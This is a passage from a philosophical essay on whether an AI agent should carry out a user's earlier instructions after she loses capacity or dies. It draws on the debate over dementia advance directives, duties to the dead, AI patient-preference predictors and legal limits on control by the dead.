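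Mariqueo-Russell leaves open whether the desire must still exist when its object comes about. If it need not, the theory is a prior-desire view, and publication in the fourth year is worth about as much as in the third. If it must, the value under the averaging rule drops from nearly its full amount to nothing when the last trace of the wish disappears. Almost all the value of publishing then depends on a date that neither Marta's doctors nor her agent could identify. The exact date matters little on the simpler rule, because the benefit has already faded by the time the wish disappears.

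## The comparison with advance directives

Marta's concerts raise much the same question as advance directives in medicine. Someone who expects to lose capacity can use an advance directive to state what care they want afterwards or to appoint someone to decide for them. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether such a statement should govern the care of a patient who has forgotten it or now seems to want the opposite.

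### Written instructions and appointed decision-makers

A living will gives doctors written instructions, such as not to prolong the patient's life in a persistent vegetative state, or to continue treatment no matter what happens. The other kind of advance directive names someone, called a proxy or surrogate, to make decisions when the patient can't.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the order of priority that most lawyers and medical ethicists accept:

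1. Follow the patient's written instructions, if there are any.
2. Otherwise, use the patient's past decisions and values to work out what they would have chosen. This is the "substituted judgment" standard.
3. If nobody knows enough about the patient to do that, do what is best for them. This is the "best interests" standard.

The order suits permanently unconscious patients, who can't have new interests that conflict with their old ones. It causes more trouble after a stroke or in dementia, when a patient may have forgotten what they used to care about but still enjoy gardening, music or company.

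### Margo's directive

The best-known example is Margo, a woman with advanced dementia whom a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described as "one of the happiest people I have known". In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines that Margo had once signed a directive refusing anything beyond palliative treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. He concludes that her doctors should follow the directive, both out of respect for her autonomy and for her own good (recounted in Bae 2018, *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*).

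Dworkin (1986) had already made the argument about autonomy in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*. He thinks we should respect people's choices, even ones that seem bad for them, because autonomy lets people shape their lives around their own values. Someone who wants that kind of control will naturally care about how their life ends, including any years with dementia. Dworkin rejects the view that we should respect choices because people usually know their own interests best. People also have the right to make choices that they know are against their interests, such as refusing treatment so that someone else can have it. That view would also give little support to a living will, because people are poor judges of what would be good for them in a condition they have never experienced.

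The result is precedent autonomy, the right of a person's earlier, competent decision to govern their later, incompetent self. Dworkin tests it with a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one:

- If he is competent when he begs for the transfusion, Dworkin thinks doctors should give it, because he is making a new autonomous choice.
- If an accident has left him temporarily deranged, and he would be appalled by the transfusion after recovering, Dworkin thinks giving it would violate his autonomy.
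- If he is competent but will regret the transfusion tomorrow, doctors should still give it. The predicted regret therefore can't explain the verdict about the deranged man.

Dworkin infers that only a competent change of mind can cancel an earlier competent decision. He accepts the harsh consequence that respecting a patient's autonomy may mean refusing their pleas for life-saving treatment. He adds that there may be good reasons to treat the patient anyway, but that doing so would violate their autonomy.

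The deranged Witness is a favourable case for Dworkin because the man will recover. We can easily think that he still has his religious convictions and that the accident has only stopped him from acting on them. Margo's old values will not return, so someone could agree with Dworkin about the Witness and still doubt that Margo's directive should bind her.

Precedent autonomy also excludes many patients, because Dworkin requires evidence that the patient actually considered the present circumstances in the past and made a decision about them. It isn't enough for relatives to argue that refusing treatment would fit the patient's character.

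### Would following the directive be good for her?

Dworkin's argument about Margo's own good depends on a distinction between experiential and critical interests. People have an experiential interest in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. They have a critical interest in what they value becoming a reality, whether or not they experience it. An adult who loved dolls as a child gains nothing from being given one now if she would no longer enjoy it. But if a sailor cared about preserving his beautiful wooden boat, Dworkin thinks it makes sense to look after it for his sake even after he dies.

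Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, reconstructs the rest of Dworkin's argument. Dworkin assumes that critical interests matter more than experiential ones, and that patients at Margo's stage have only experiential interests left. He concludes that Margo's earlier interest in avoiding a life with dementia takes priority over her present enjoyment. He compares the last stage of a life to the last scene of a play, which can affect the quality of the whole work.

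The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser defended the patient's present interests. On her view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to a 1986 article, a surrogate has to decide how the patient's life should go from now on. It may be sad that some of the patient's past interests went unfulfilled, but nothing anyone does today can change the past. On this view, Margo's doctors should treat her pneumonia because she enjoys her life. Dworkin replies that people can still satisfy some past interests, as in the example of the sailor's boat.

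Hawkins agrees with Dresser about what is good for the patient. Her example is Rupina, who signed a directive much like Margo's and now has Alzheimer's disease. Rupina is happy most of the time and has told her carers that she is afraid of dying. Hawkins thinks antibiotics would be best for Rupina, and considers three reasons someone might give for counting Rupina's past desires instead.

The first is that Rupina formed those desires as a competent adult. Hawkins replies that people often achieve what they have carefully chosen and find they are no better off. Careful thought makes a desire a better guide to what is good for someone, but the desire can still be mistaken.

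Someone might also say that the earlier Rupina has interests of her own, and that following the directive benefits her. Richard similarly thinks that publishing the bird records benefits Marta as she was in Year 2. Hawkins objects that past selves would then have claims all the time. She imagines Fariya, who spends years hoping to publish her poems but then decides to become a literary critic. Fariya now thinks that having published poetry would damage her career. Hawkins thinks that a friend who publishes the old poems harms Fariya, and nobody would weigh the interests of the former poet.

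Fariya changed her mind, as Gary did about Japan, so her case gives little guidance about Marta's bird records. A better objection for Marta's case is Hawkins's argument that dividing a life into selves with separate interests leaves no clear way to say what is good for the whole person.

The remaining reason, Dworkin's own, is that following the directive improves Rupina's life as a whole. Hawkins takes this reason most seriously, but she denies that improving the shape of a life is ever, by itself, a reason to do something for the person's benefit. She allows that doctors may have a separate reason to respect the directive, so she doesn't conclude that they must ignore it.

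### People with dementia can still value things

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Agnieszka Jaworska accepts much of Dworkin's framework but disputes his key claim that people with dementia can no longer have critical interests. She also questions whether they have all lost the capacity for autonomy.

Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines two abilities, valuing things and acting on those values. Dementia can take away the second and leave the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease who still believes that family ties matter and that helping others is good, but whose memory is so poor that she can't work out how to act on either belief. Dworkin would let her earlier wishes govern because she can't run her own life. Jaworska thinks that her present values should guide her care, and that a surrogate should help her act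 on them.

On this view, surrogates need to find out what the patient still cares about, which takes more than a test of memory or reasoning. Suppose that after her stroke Marta grows anxious whenever her grandson leaves, and tries to give him her biscuits to take home. She may still value looking after him, even though she no longer understands the monthly payments. The payments would then have some connection to her present values, although in the original example she has no wish about the payments themselves.

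Seana Shiffrin sets the threshold lower still. She thinks controlling one's own experiences by making choices is an important part of autonomy, and that people who can still do so deserve protection. If Marta turns away from the concert hall, she is exercising her will even if she can't connect the choice to any deeper value. Dworkin's defenders can reply that choices expressing a person's values are especially important. That may be true, but it seems a weak reason to make a frightened person go somewhere she is trying to get away from.

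### The objection that the patient is a different person

Dworkin's argument assumes that the patient is the same person who signed the directive. On some theories, personal identity depends on psychological continuity, such as connections of memory and character. If severe dementia breaks those connections, the person who signed the directive no longer exists, and her instructions concern somebody else. Dresser used this argument in 1986. Dworkin thinks identity survives even the most serious dementia, but he admits that many of his conclusions would fail if it didn't.

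The objection would also change Marta's case. If the original Marta ceased to exist at the end of Year 3, the bird records appear after her death in both versions. She would then not benefit in either version on the view that the benefit comes at the later of the two times, because that view requires her to exist when the benefit begins.

This is hard to believe about Marta, who still loves music. It would also mean that the woman in Years 4 to 6 was living on a dead stranger's savings. In the most severe cases, it is easier to believe that the earlier person is gone, but even then the directive might still bind the patient. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock suggest that if the later individual is no longer a person, the earlier person has something like a property right over what happens to that individual, much as people have over their own corpses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls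 this controversial, because someone with severe dementia, unlike a corpse, is still conscious.

Jeff McMahan offers a less drastic version, in which the same individual survives but the psychological ties between the earlier and later stages are so weak that the individual at either stage has little reason for self-interested concern about the other. McMahan still gives priority to the earlier interests when the two conflict, partly because they belong to the longer and richer part of the life. He also thinks a patient with severe dementia has no strong interest in living on. Jaworska disagrees, arguing that a patient's vital interest in surviving can outweigh even a serious earlier interest in how the life story ends.

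### A Dutch case

In 2016 a doctor in a Dutch nursing home ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. While competent, she had written that she wanted euthanasia and did not want to live in a home for people with dementia. She had also written that she wanted euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right. In the nursing home, she sometimes said she wanted to die and at other times said it was too soon. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. When she moved to get up during the procedure, her relatives held her down while the doctor finished.

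A court in The Hague acquitted the doctor of criminal charges in 2019. In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that a doctor may act on an earlier written request from a patient whose advanced dementia prevents them from expressing a wish. The other legal requirements still apply, including unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. Doctors may interpret the document using what else they know about the patient's intentions. They must also watch for behaviour or remarks suggesting that the request doesn't fit the patient's present condition.

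The ruling gives the earlier decision more authority than Dresser would, but a doctor must still judge the patient's present suffering, so it would not permit euthanasia for someone as contented as Margo. It also permits doctors to act on the directive without requiring them to. The court was deciding what the law allows, which leaves open whether dying benefited the woman.

### How the debate relates to desire theories

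Dworkin's position resembles a prior-desire view, because he still counts a wish that the patient can no longer hold. His exception for people who changed their minds while competent matches Asker's distinction between abandoned and lost desires. Dresser's position resembles concurrentism, because she considers only the patient's present and future interests.

However, neither argument rests on desire satisfaction. Precedent autonomy protects choices that are bad for the person as well as good ones, so it can't show that following a directive benefits anyone. Dworkin's argument about Margo's good concerns benefit, but Hawkins points out that it presupposes no particular theory of well-being. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter, could also accept Dresser's conclusion.

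Vogelstein's *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* offers a closer parallel to concurrentism. It argues that respecting someone's autonomy requires honouring only the desires they can currently be said to have. But this too is a claim about autonomy, so a concurrentist about well-being could reject it and hold that Marta's daughter should respect Marta's old wishes even though doing so does Marta no good.

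Dworkin's distinction between interests fits Marta's instructions quite well. Her interest in concerts was probably experiential, like the child's interest in dolls. The bird records resemble the sailor's boat. The payments to her grandson resemble another of his examples, a parent's interest in a child's success. Dworkin's view would therefore support continuing the records and the payments, but probably not the concerts.

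Margo's case is less helpful for the records than for the concerts, because publishing the records in Year 5 wouldn't conflict with anything Marta now wants. Dresser could allow publication for other people's sake while denying that it helps Marta, so someone can agree with Dresser about Margo and still let the agent publish.

### How stable treatment preferences are

A directive can also go out of date while its author is still competent. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that asked people about their preferences more than once. Twenty-four had usable figures, and in 17 of those, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it. The studies differed too much to combine their results into one overall figure.

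A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), is less reassuring. It covered 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, more than half the patients changed a goal or preference at least once. Among the better-quality studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional assessment.

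The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each patient has a 15% chance of giving a different answer from one assessment to the next. The share who change at least once over *n* assessments is then

1 − 0.85^(n − 1)

| Number of assessments | Stable from one assessment to the next | Changed at least once |
|---|---|---|
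| 2 | 85% | 15% |
| 3 | 85% | 28% |
| 5 | 85% | 48% |
| 7 | 85% | 62% |

The same patients' preferences can look stable or unstable depending on which figure a researcher reports. When a study gave several figures for instability, Murali and colleagues used the highest, which makes instability look more common. Even so, their results support asking people again what they want, especially after a hospital stay or when they learn more about their prognosis.

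The reviews differ on whether advance care planning makes preferences more stable. Auriemma and colleagues found more stable preferences among people who had done such planning. In the newer review, three trials found no significant link between a planning intervention and changes in preferences, and one study found more changes among patients who already had a plan.

All these studies depend on patients who can answer questions, so they show how often people change their minds but provide much less evidence about people who can no longer form a view. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* usefully distinguishes a patient's preferences about a future condition from the preferences of the future person in that condition. Margo's directive is good evidence of her earlier preferences, but her happiness may be better evidence of what she prefers now.

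### How well surrogates predict

Surrogates often guess patients' wishes wrongly, so appointing one doesn't reliably solve the problem of outdated documents. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients and their surrogates answered the same questions about hypothetical illnesses. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates predicted the patients' answers 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

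A newer review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports a median agreement of 71%. Half of the results fell between 64% and 75%, and the full range was 33% to 100%. The review includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates were more accurate when they had discussed preferences with the patient beforehand. A 1997 study of 60 pairs also found that surrogates did better after hearing the patient discuss their values with a researcher. Both studies are small, but they suggest that some conversations help.

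Surrogates are more reliable than some writers claim. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes them as no more reliable than chance, but a coin toss between accepting and refusing treatment would be right only half the time.

The measure also favours one side of the philosophical debate, because it counts a surrogate as correct only if they give the answer the competent patient gave. A surrogate who saw how happy Margo was and chose antibiotics would be wrong by this standard, though Dresser would say they had chosen well. Surrogates can also do things that these tests don't measure, such as noticing that a patient is in pain. The US President's Council on Bioethics argued that no legal document can replace loving choices made on the spot.

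### Letting AI speak for patients

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) notes that when a patient has nobody who knows them well, responsibility may fall to a hospital or other institution that does not know them either. For the study, researchers built a prototype AI agent and asked 15 participants in four workshops to train it as their proxy for future care. The study is more useful for designing such tools than for judging whether they would work, because it had few participants and none of them was relying on the agent for an actual medical decision.

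*The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the Hastings Center Report, considers going further and giving a chatbot the authority to make medical decisions once its user loses capacity. Such a "roboagent" could be an AI companion that already knows the patient or a chatbot that has not been trained on the patient's values. The essay raises concerns about bias, consent, family trust and the effect on doctors, and calls for the law to clarify roboagents' status.

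Other proposals would use AI to advise the people who decide for the patient. Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a Patient Preference Predictor in 2014, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. They wanted to survey large numbers of people about their backgrounds, values and treatment preferences, and use the results to estimate what an incapacitated patient would probably choose. Critics objected that a patient's age or religion shouldn't determine their treatment. In response, a later group proposed a personalised version, the P4, based on a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own data. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, the group compares the P4 to a "digital psychological twin" and argues that the objections don't rule out developing it.

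The personalised version has critics too. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects it in favour of a different AI tool. Another worry is that a program could predict the right answer without understanding the patient's reasons for it, which would matter when doctors faced a situation the data didn't cover.

Tests so far are limited. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best of its three models was 70.6% accurate. That is close to the usual figure for human surrogates, but all three models did better than the participants' partners in a direct comparison. The test covered only one decision, and its accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 65% did, a program that always answered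 yes would be right 65% of the time.

Language models have had similar results in predicting the choices of an average patient. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* cites earlier work in which they were about 70% accurate. The paper itself tests GPT-4 on the harder task of predicting individual decisions about accepting a kidney transplant, using synthetic data based on real patients' answers.

As of October 2025, no hospital had deployed an AI surrogate, according to experts interviewed for *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* (Belanger, 2025). One researcher, Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, was taking the first steps towards a pilot in the United States.

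Even a very accurate prediction would not satisfy Dworkin's conditions for precedent autonomy, because a prediction isn't a decision the patient made. In his view, evidence about what a patient would have chosen can only help establish what is best for them. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using AI predictions for that purpose. Marta's agent could similarly use her old playlists to choose music she would enjoy in Year 4, without claiming she had authorised its choice.

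### How an agent's instructions differ

The law usually requires some formality before a document can have life-or-death consequences. In England and Wales, an advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be in writing, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if the person's life is at risk. Marta, by contrast, could have instructed her agent in a few casual sentences. A witness or a form shows that the person meant the instruction to apply after they lost capacity, though it doesn't make the wish wiser. If the agent asked Marta about illness and death in Year 1, her answers could show the same about her instructions.

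A living will has no effect until somebody reads it. The doctor or relative who reads it can look at the patient, think about what she meant and notice if the document doesn't fit her situation. An AI agent can interpret an instruction and carry it out before any person has considered the wording or the user's situation.

Most of the debate about directives concerns refusals. In England and Wales, a patient can refuse a treatment in advance but can't compel doctors to provide one. Patients who refuse treatment are asking others to leave their bodies alone, which they have a strong right to demand. Marta instructed an agent to spend money, send a car and publish records. Auriemma and colleagues found that refusals are more stable than requests, which is another reason not to treat the two alike.

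A directive may govern only a handful of decisions, each with a doctor present, but an agent could make thousands. Suppose Marta's agent makes 20 small choices a day during Years 4 to 6, or 21,900 altogether. If it were right 99% of the time, it would make 219 mistakes. At the 70% accuracy typical of medical surrogates, it would make 6,570. Many of the mistakes would be trivial, but nobody could check every choice, and a small misunderstanding of Marta's wishes could affect hundreds of them.

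Margo's family would grieve if she died of pneumonia, but the treatment would be done to her body. Marta's agent affects others much more directly. Her grandson may plan his training around the payments, and publishing a nest site could help an egg thief find it. Margo's right to refuse treatment doesn't imply a similar right to decide what happens to others.

Patients can also revoke some directives more easily than they can stop an agent. The Uniform Rights of the Terminally Ill Act, a 1989 model law for US states, lets patients revoke a living will at any time, whatever their mental condition. Under such a rule, Rupina might cancel her directive by saying that she wants to live. Dworkin would object that she is no longer competent to change her mind, but the rule avoids letting someone die while they are asking for help. Marta might cry when the car arrives, but the agent would still book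 another car for the next concert unless a carer told it that she was upset.

Directives about care end at death because there is no more care to give, so, like a durable power of attorney, they offer no model for version B. Dworkin's example of the sailor and his boat is more relevant to that version, but it illustrates a claim about interests, not a rule of medical law.

### Taking Marta to a concert

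Marta's concert instruction fails Dworkin's own test for precedent autonomy. When she gave it, she wasn't considering a stroke that would make crowds frightening, so she made no decision about her present circumstances for the agent to respect.

Suppose she had considered it. She might have told the agent that being a concertgoer was central to who she was, and that it should keep sending the car even if she became ill and tried to refuse. This would give Dworkin a much stronger reason to follow the instruction. The main views would then give these answers:

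| View | Her original instruction | An instruction that expects her fear |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin's precedent autonomy | Doesn't require the outing | Supports the outing, though other reasons may outweigh it |
| Dresser's focus on present interests | Stay at home | Stay at home |
| Jaworska, if Marta can still value things | Follow her present values | Follow her present values |
| Shiffrin's protection of present choices | Stay at home | Stay at home |
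| The later Marta is a different person | Stay at home | Stay at home |

Even with the stronger instruction, Dworkin has only an argument about autonomy, which doesn't show that the outing would be good for Marta. She presumably valued listening to music among other people who loved it, and she can't do that while she is terrified and looking for the exit.

It might not even get that far without a carer, who would have to dress Marta, lead her to the car and stay beside her in the hall. The carer would see that something was wrong long before the agent did. The agent should therefore let the carer turn the car away without proving that Marta has revoked anything, and it should ask before booking another.

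## Reasons to carry out instructions other than benefit to the person

A carer can turn Marta's car away because of what a crowded hall would do to her. After her death nothing can frighten her, yet many people would still feel bound by what she asked for. They think that families should honour wills, and that doctors shouldn't take organs from someone who refused to donate them. Choo considers an objection that uses this feeling to argue for posthumous benefit:

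1. People ought to honour wills and refusals of organ donation.
2. They would have no such duty unless ignoring these wishes were bad for the person who has died.
3. So events after a person's death can be good or bad for that person.

Few people want to give up the first premise. The second is much less plausible, because it assumes that the duty can only come from the person's good. People owe each other many things for other reasons. For example, someone who borrows £20 from a millionaire has to pay it back, even if the millionaire would never notice the difference.

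Choo suggests that desire theorists should look outside well-being for the explanation, though he leaves the details for another paper. Citing Krister Bykvist's work on the moral relevance of past preferences, he notes that many desires people have while alive still seem to matter to what others should do after they die. This claim is about how to act, so it can be true even if a concurrentist is right that satisfying those desires benefits nobody.

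Dees (2019), in *Primum Non Nocere Mortuis*, gives a test case. Antonio has told his family all his life that he wants to be buried intact. When he dies, his wife Claire authorises the doctors to take his organs, reasoning that he no longer has interests and that the organs could save other people. If Claire acts wrongly, a good account of duties concerning the dead should explain why.

### Promises

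Suppose Marta's daughter promised in Year 2 to see the bird records published. Brink (2005), in *Do people have a moral obligation to comply with someone's last wishes?*, thinks that such a promise creates an obligation. Without a promise or a role such as executor, he thinks whether there is an obligation depends on the relationship and on what the wish is about. This explains why the daughter is obliged to get the records published and a neighbour isn't, but not why it is wrong to take Antonio's organs if neither Claire nor the doctors promised him anything.

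A common objection is that a promise to a dead person is owed to nobody. In *Are There Duties To The Dead?*, Ott imagines a Mrs White who devoted much of her working life to a small laundromat. After she dies, her son Jimmy wonders whether he has to keep it going. Ott asks who Jimmy could owe this to, since his mother no longer exists, and concludes that there are no duties to the dead.

If Jimmy had made a promise, he could answer that he owes it to the woman who heard it to keep his word. People do seem able to treat someone unfairly after that person's death, as when a historian blames a dead general for another man's defeat. The historian's friends might well tell him that he hadn't been fair to the general, which suggests that the complaint isn't only, as a sceptic would say, that he failed his readers.

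Even if such promises bind, they have limits. Lam (2019) points out in *The Invisible Hand from the Grave* that deathbed promises are conditional and don't last forever, and that nobody has to keep one that demands a serious moral or financial sacrifice. People usually get out of a promise when the other person cancels it, as the artist does in Asker's gallery example, but a dead person can't do that. Marta can't release her daughter in Year 5 or Year 8, so her daughter has to judge whether Marta would have released her.

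### Respect for a choice made with capacity

Respect could explain Antonio's case better because it doesn't depend on a promise. He had the right to decide what happened to his body and did so while competent, so even doctors who had never met him could be expected to leave his body alone.

A past preference can keep some moral weight. Bykvist says of the dying atheist that each stage of a life deserves to have its autonomy respected. This also seems to give some weight to Marta's choice in Year 2 about the bird records, because no later stage of her life objects to it.

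But Antonio's wish, like most advance directives, is a refusal, and respect is a weaker reason to grant requests for other people's time or money. While Marta was well, her neighbours respected her project by not interfering with it, and none of them had to help with the index. It is unclear why her stroke or death would oblige them to do more.

Lam doubts that disrespect wrongs the dead. He imagines a lie about a dead woman, where nobody alive cares about her reputation and telling the lie shows no bad character. He thinks nothing would then be wrong with the lie. He may be right about that case, but his view is harder to believe about Antonio, whose complaint would be that his wife overruled a decision that was his to make.

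### Friendship

Dorsey (2022), in *Friendship and the Wishes of the Dead*, argues that the wishes of the dead matter because of the friendships living people had with them. If a friend wants to deliver a present to her mother, you have a reason to help, even though the present is for her mother's benefit. Dorsey thinks this reason comes from the friendship itself, and that the friendship can still give people reasons after the friend has died.

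He also argues against explaining these reasons by well-being. As Choo reports the argument, many of the desires people have while alive concern only other people's good, yet those desires seem to matter as much after death as the rest. Marta's daughter might feel equally bound by the payments and the bird records. If the records could be good for Marta but the payments never were, Marta's good can't be what binds her daughter in both cases.

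This is a strong argument, though someone could reply that both wishes concerned Marta's own life, since she wanted to be the grandmother who helped. That reply works less well for wishes less connected to her life. If Marta had asked her daughter to send £50 to a flood appeal in a country Marta had never visited, her daughter would still have a reason to send it.

Friendship does not easily explain why strangers should carry out a person's instructions. Antonio's doctors were never his friends, and a probate judge rarely knew the person whose will is in dispute. Dorsey extends his account to a "civic" relationship between people and the political institutions they live under. He thinks this relationship exists even under an autocrat, whose decisions partly respond to his subjects. It may help to explain why courts honour wills, but it seems a roundabout way to explain why a surgeon should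 not remove Antonio's kidneys.

The account is more convincing within families. Franchitti (2026) observes in *I Owe It To Her* that people in close relationships don't expect their commitments to each other's interests to stop when one of them dies. Someone who remembers that a dead friend hated yellow will take flowers of another colour to the grave without needing to be told.

### Relatives, beneficiaries and people making plans

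The simplest reason to continue Marta's payments is that her grandson needs the money and would suffer if it stopped without warning. But his need would be just as strong a reason to help him if the instruction had never existed. If a cousin needed £200 a month more urgently, need alone would favour the cousin. In Antonio's case, the interests of living people mostly support Claire, because patients are waiting for organs.

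Living people also gain from a general practice of following instructions. Parents want to provide for their children after they die, so societies have created wills and courts to enforce them. Dees attributes this explanation of wills to philosophers including Ernest Partridge, who thinks nothing can harm the dead. *Restricting Testamentary Freedom* (2013), an article in the Fordham Law Review, gives an economic version of the argument. If people expected courts to override their instructions for the beneficiaries' sake, they might save less and change the gifts they make while alive. Beneficiaries as a group could then be worse off, even if some gained from a court's intervention.

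Dees thinks this explanation might work for organ donation, where hospitals and procurement organisations have rules that people rely on. It works less well in another of his cases. Tyrone, who was unenthusiastic about having children, dies in a car accident at 27. His mother, Carla, orders doctors to retrieve his sperm so that she can have a grandchild. Almost nobody plans for this situation, so Carla upsets no established expectations. If she still seems to wrong her son, the practice can't be the reason.

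He also objects that the explanation undermines itself. If the dead have no interests, people should learn to stop projecting themselves into the future, and societies shouldn't build institutions that encourage the illusion. But Marta can believe that nothing will be good or bad for her after she dies and still care what happens to her grandson, and a reliable system of wills helps her act on that concern.

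Dees prefers a direct answer, in which a life is something like a work of art that others can damage after its maker dies. A man with a hammer damaged Michelangelo's *Pietà* in 1972, more than 400 years after the sculptor's death. Dees thinks later events can similarly harm a dead person's life as a whole without changing their well-being, which he limits to lived experience. Desire theorists define well-being more broadly, so they may see this as another version of posthumous harm.

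### When software carries out the instruction

These are all reasons for people to carry out instructions. An AI agent complicates them because it can carry out an instruction that no particular person has a duty to carry out.

If the agent told Marta in Year 1, "I'll keep paying him until he qualifies," it didn't make a promise, because software can't take on an obligation or answer for breaking one. The company providing the agent might have made one, depending on what it sold her. If she paid in advance for ten years of service after her death, the company committed itself to providing that service. If she rented a general assistant by the month, the company probably made no such commitment, and it would break no promise by closing her account when the subscription lapsed.

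Her daughter's promise is different because the daughter can keep it by using the agent, much as she could keep a promise to deliver a parcel by hiring a courier. The duty is still hers, so she has to act if the courier loses the parcel, and she hasn't kept her word if the agent fills the bird records with invented sightings.

Other people may owe Marta's choices a more limited respect. An engineer with access to the agent shouldn't redirect her payments or put his own name on her index. But this respect doesn't require the provider to run the agent for as long as it has work left. The provider was never Marta's friend, so Dorsey's account gives it little reason to continue beyond whatever it owes any member of the same society.

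If the provider closes in Year 5, the work doesn't automatically pass to Marta's family. Brink suggests that some relatives may be "quasi-executors" with duties to carry out a person's last wishes. But a task that took the agent an afternoon might take Marta's daughter 300 hours, and Marta may never have asked her to do it. Love for her mother gives her a reason to help with the records, but she can reasonably weigh it against her job and her own children, or find a bird society willing to finish the records.

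### Control by the dead over the living

Lam imagines a country where people can leave a "perpetual vote" in their wills, which is then cast in every election after they die. Almost everyone would reject this, partly because the dead would be "perpetually underinformed", unable to learn about new technology or notice that a party has changed its policies. He argues that the same objection applies to letting the dead control wealth. A husband can leave money to his wife on condition that she smokes at least five cigarettes a day, even though company founders can't bind their firms to business decisions after they die.

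Lam grants, for the sake of argument, that events can harm the dead. In his example, a man spends his life on a homeopathic cure for pneumonia and wants his book published. The living can see that the book is dangerous but publish it out of respect, and hundreds of readers die after relying on it. Lam says that if people can wrong the author by making his life's work pointless, they can also wrong him by making it harmful. Only the living know whether they would be making it pointless or harmful, so they have to decide based on what is best for the world they live in.

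Dorsey reads Lam as denying only that the dead have rights, while allowing that their wishes can give people reasons. But Lam also writes that the fact that a wish belongs to a dead person is "no moral reason" to carry it out. That seems too strong. If two bird societies offered to publish Marta's records equally well, and she had always preferred one of them, it would be odd to choose between them by tossing a coin. Lam's argument gives much better support for the claim that her wishes shouldn't outweigh serious harm, such as helping egg thieves find a nest.

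The law has long tried to limit how far ahead people can control property. Hirsch and Wang (1992) quote Adam Smith, who thought power over one's property after death was considerable, but nothing compared with extending it "to the end of the world". English judges developed the rule against perpetuities in the late seventeenth century. As Lam describes it, the rule roughly let someone's wishes govern property for the lifetimes of people already alive plus 21 years, or about a century in practice. To spite his family, the American railroad industrialist Wellington Burt kept all his descendants from inheriting his wealth for 91 years.

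Some of these limits have weakened. Delaware repealed its rule in 1995 for everything except real estate, and Alaska followed in 1997. Other states then competed to attract wealthy people who wanted trusts that could last forever.

Charitable gifts can also last forever, but courts have some power to vary them. Lechterman (2023), in *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, notes that a substantial share of charitable resources comes from gifts and bequests that continue to pay out after the donor's death. Under a doctrine called cy-près, if a charity's purpose becomes illegal or contrary to public policy, the money goes to the closest permissible purpose. Milton Hershey's trust funded a school for poor white male orphans, and the school can no longer turn away children who aren't white. Lam objects that the doctrine doesn't go far enough, since it wouldn't let a university move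 money from parapsychology to research on antibiotic resistance merely because that would do more good.

### An agent that doesn't get tired

Legal limits work only if somebody notices that an instruction no longer serves its purpose and acts on it. In the past, people noticed because carrying out instructions took work. Executors wanted to close the estate, trustees charged fees, and a widow who had promised to visit a grave every Sunday eventually grew too old. People also dropped instructions that had become pointless. A neighbour who had agreed to feed Marta's cat would stop when the cat died, but an agent might keep ordering the food.

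Suppose Marta had left £60,000 to pay £200 a month to whichever of her descendants was in training. If the fund earns 4% a year after inflation, it produces exactly the £2,400 a year that the payments require. How long it lasts then depends on the cost of running it. If *W* is the total taken out at the end of each year, payments and costs together, the fund lasts for

−ln(1 − 0.04 × 60,000 / *W*) / ln(1.04) years

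| Running costs per year | Total taken out per year | How long the fund lasts |
|---|---|---|
| £1,500 (a human trustee) | £3,900 | About 24 years |
| £100 (an agent) | £2,500 | About 82 years |
| Nothing | £2,400 | Forever |

The costs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. A trustee's fees would end the arrangement within a generation, even if no court reviewed it, while a cheap agent could continue it long after everyone who had known Marta was dead.

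The effects of small instructions could also add up. If a concert hall sold all 2,000 of its seats by subscription, 1% of the living subscribers died each year, and their agents kept renewing, about 440 seats would be empty every night after 25 years. Each request would be reasonable, and no single empty seat would justify a lawsuit, but together the renewals would make about a fifth of the hall unavailable to living people.

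Designers could restore some of the limits that fatigue used to provide. An agent could stop after a fixed period unless a living person confirmed the instruction, and that person could be allowed to adjust it when circumstances changed. Requiring the expiry date that AP2 leaves optional would also be safer for instructions meant to continue after the user's death.

### Marta's payments to her grandson

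While Marta's grandson is training, there are good reasons to continue the payments, whether or not they benefit her. The most important promise may be one she made herself. Suppose she told him in Year 1 that she would support him through his course, and he gave up a weekend job because of it. By continuing the payments, the agent helps keep that promise. Ott's objection doesn't apply, because the grandson is alive and can say whether he still needs the money.

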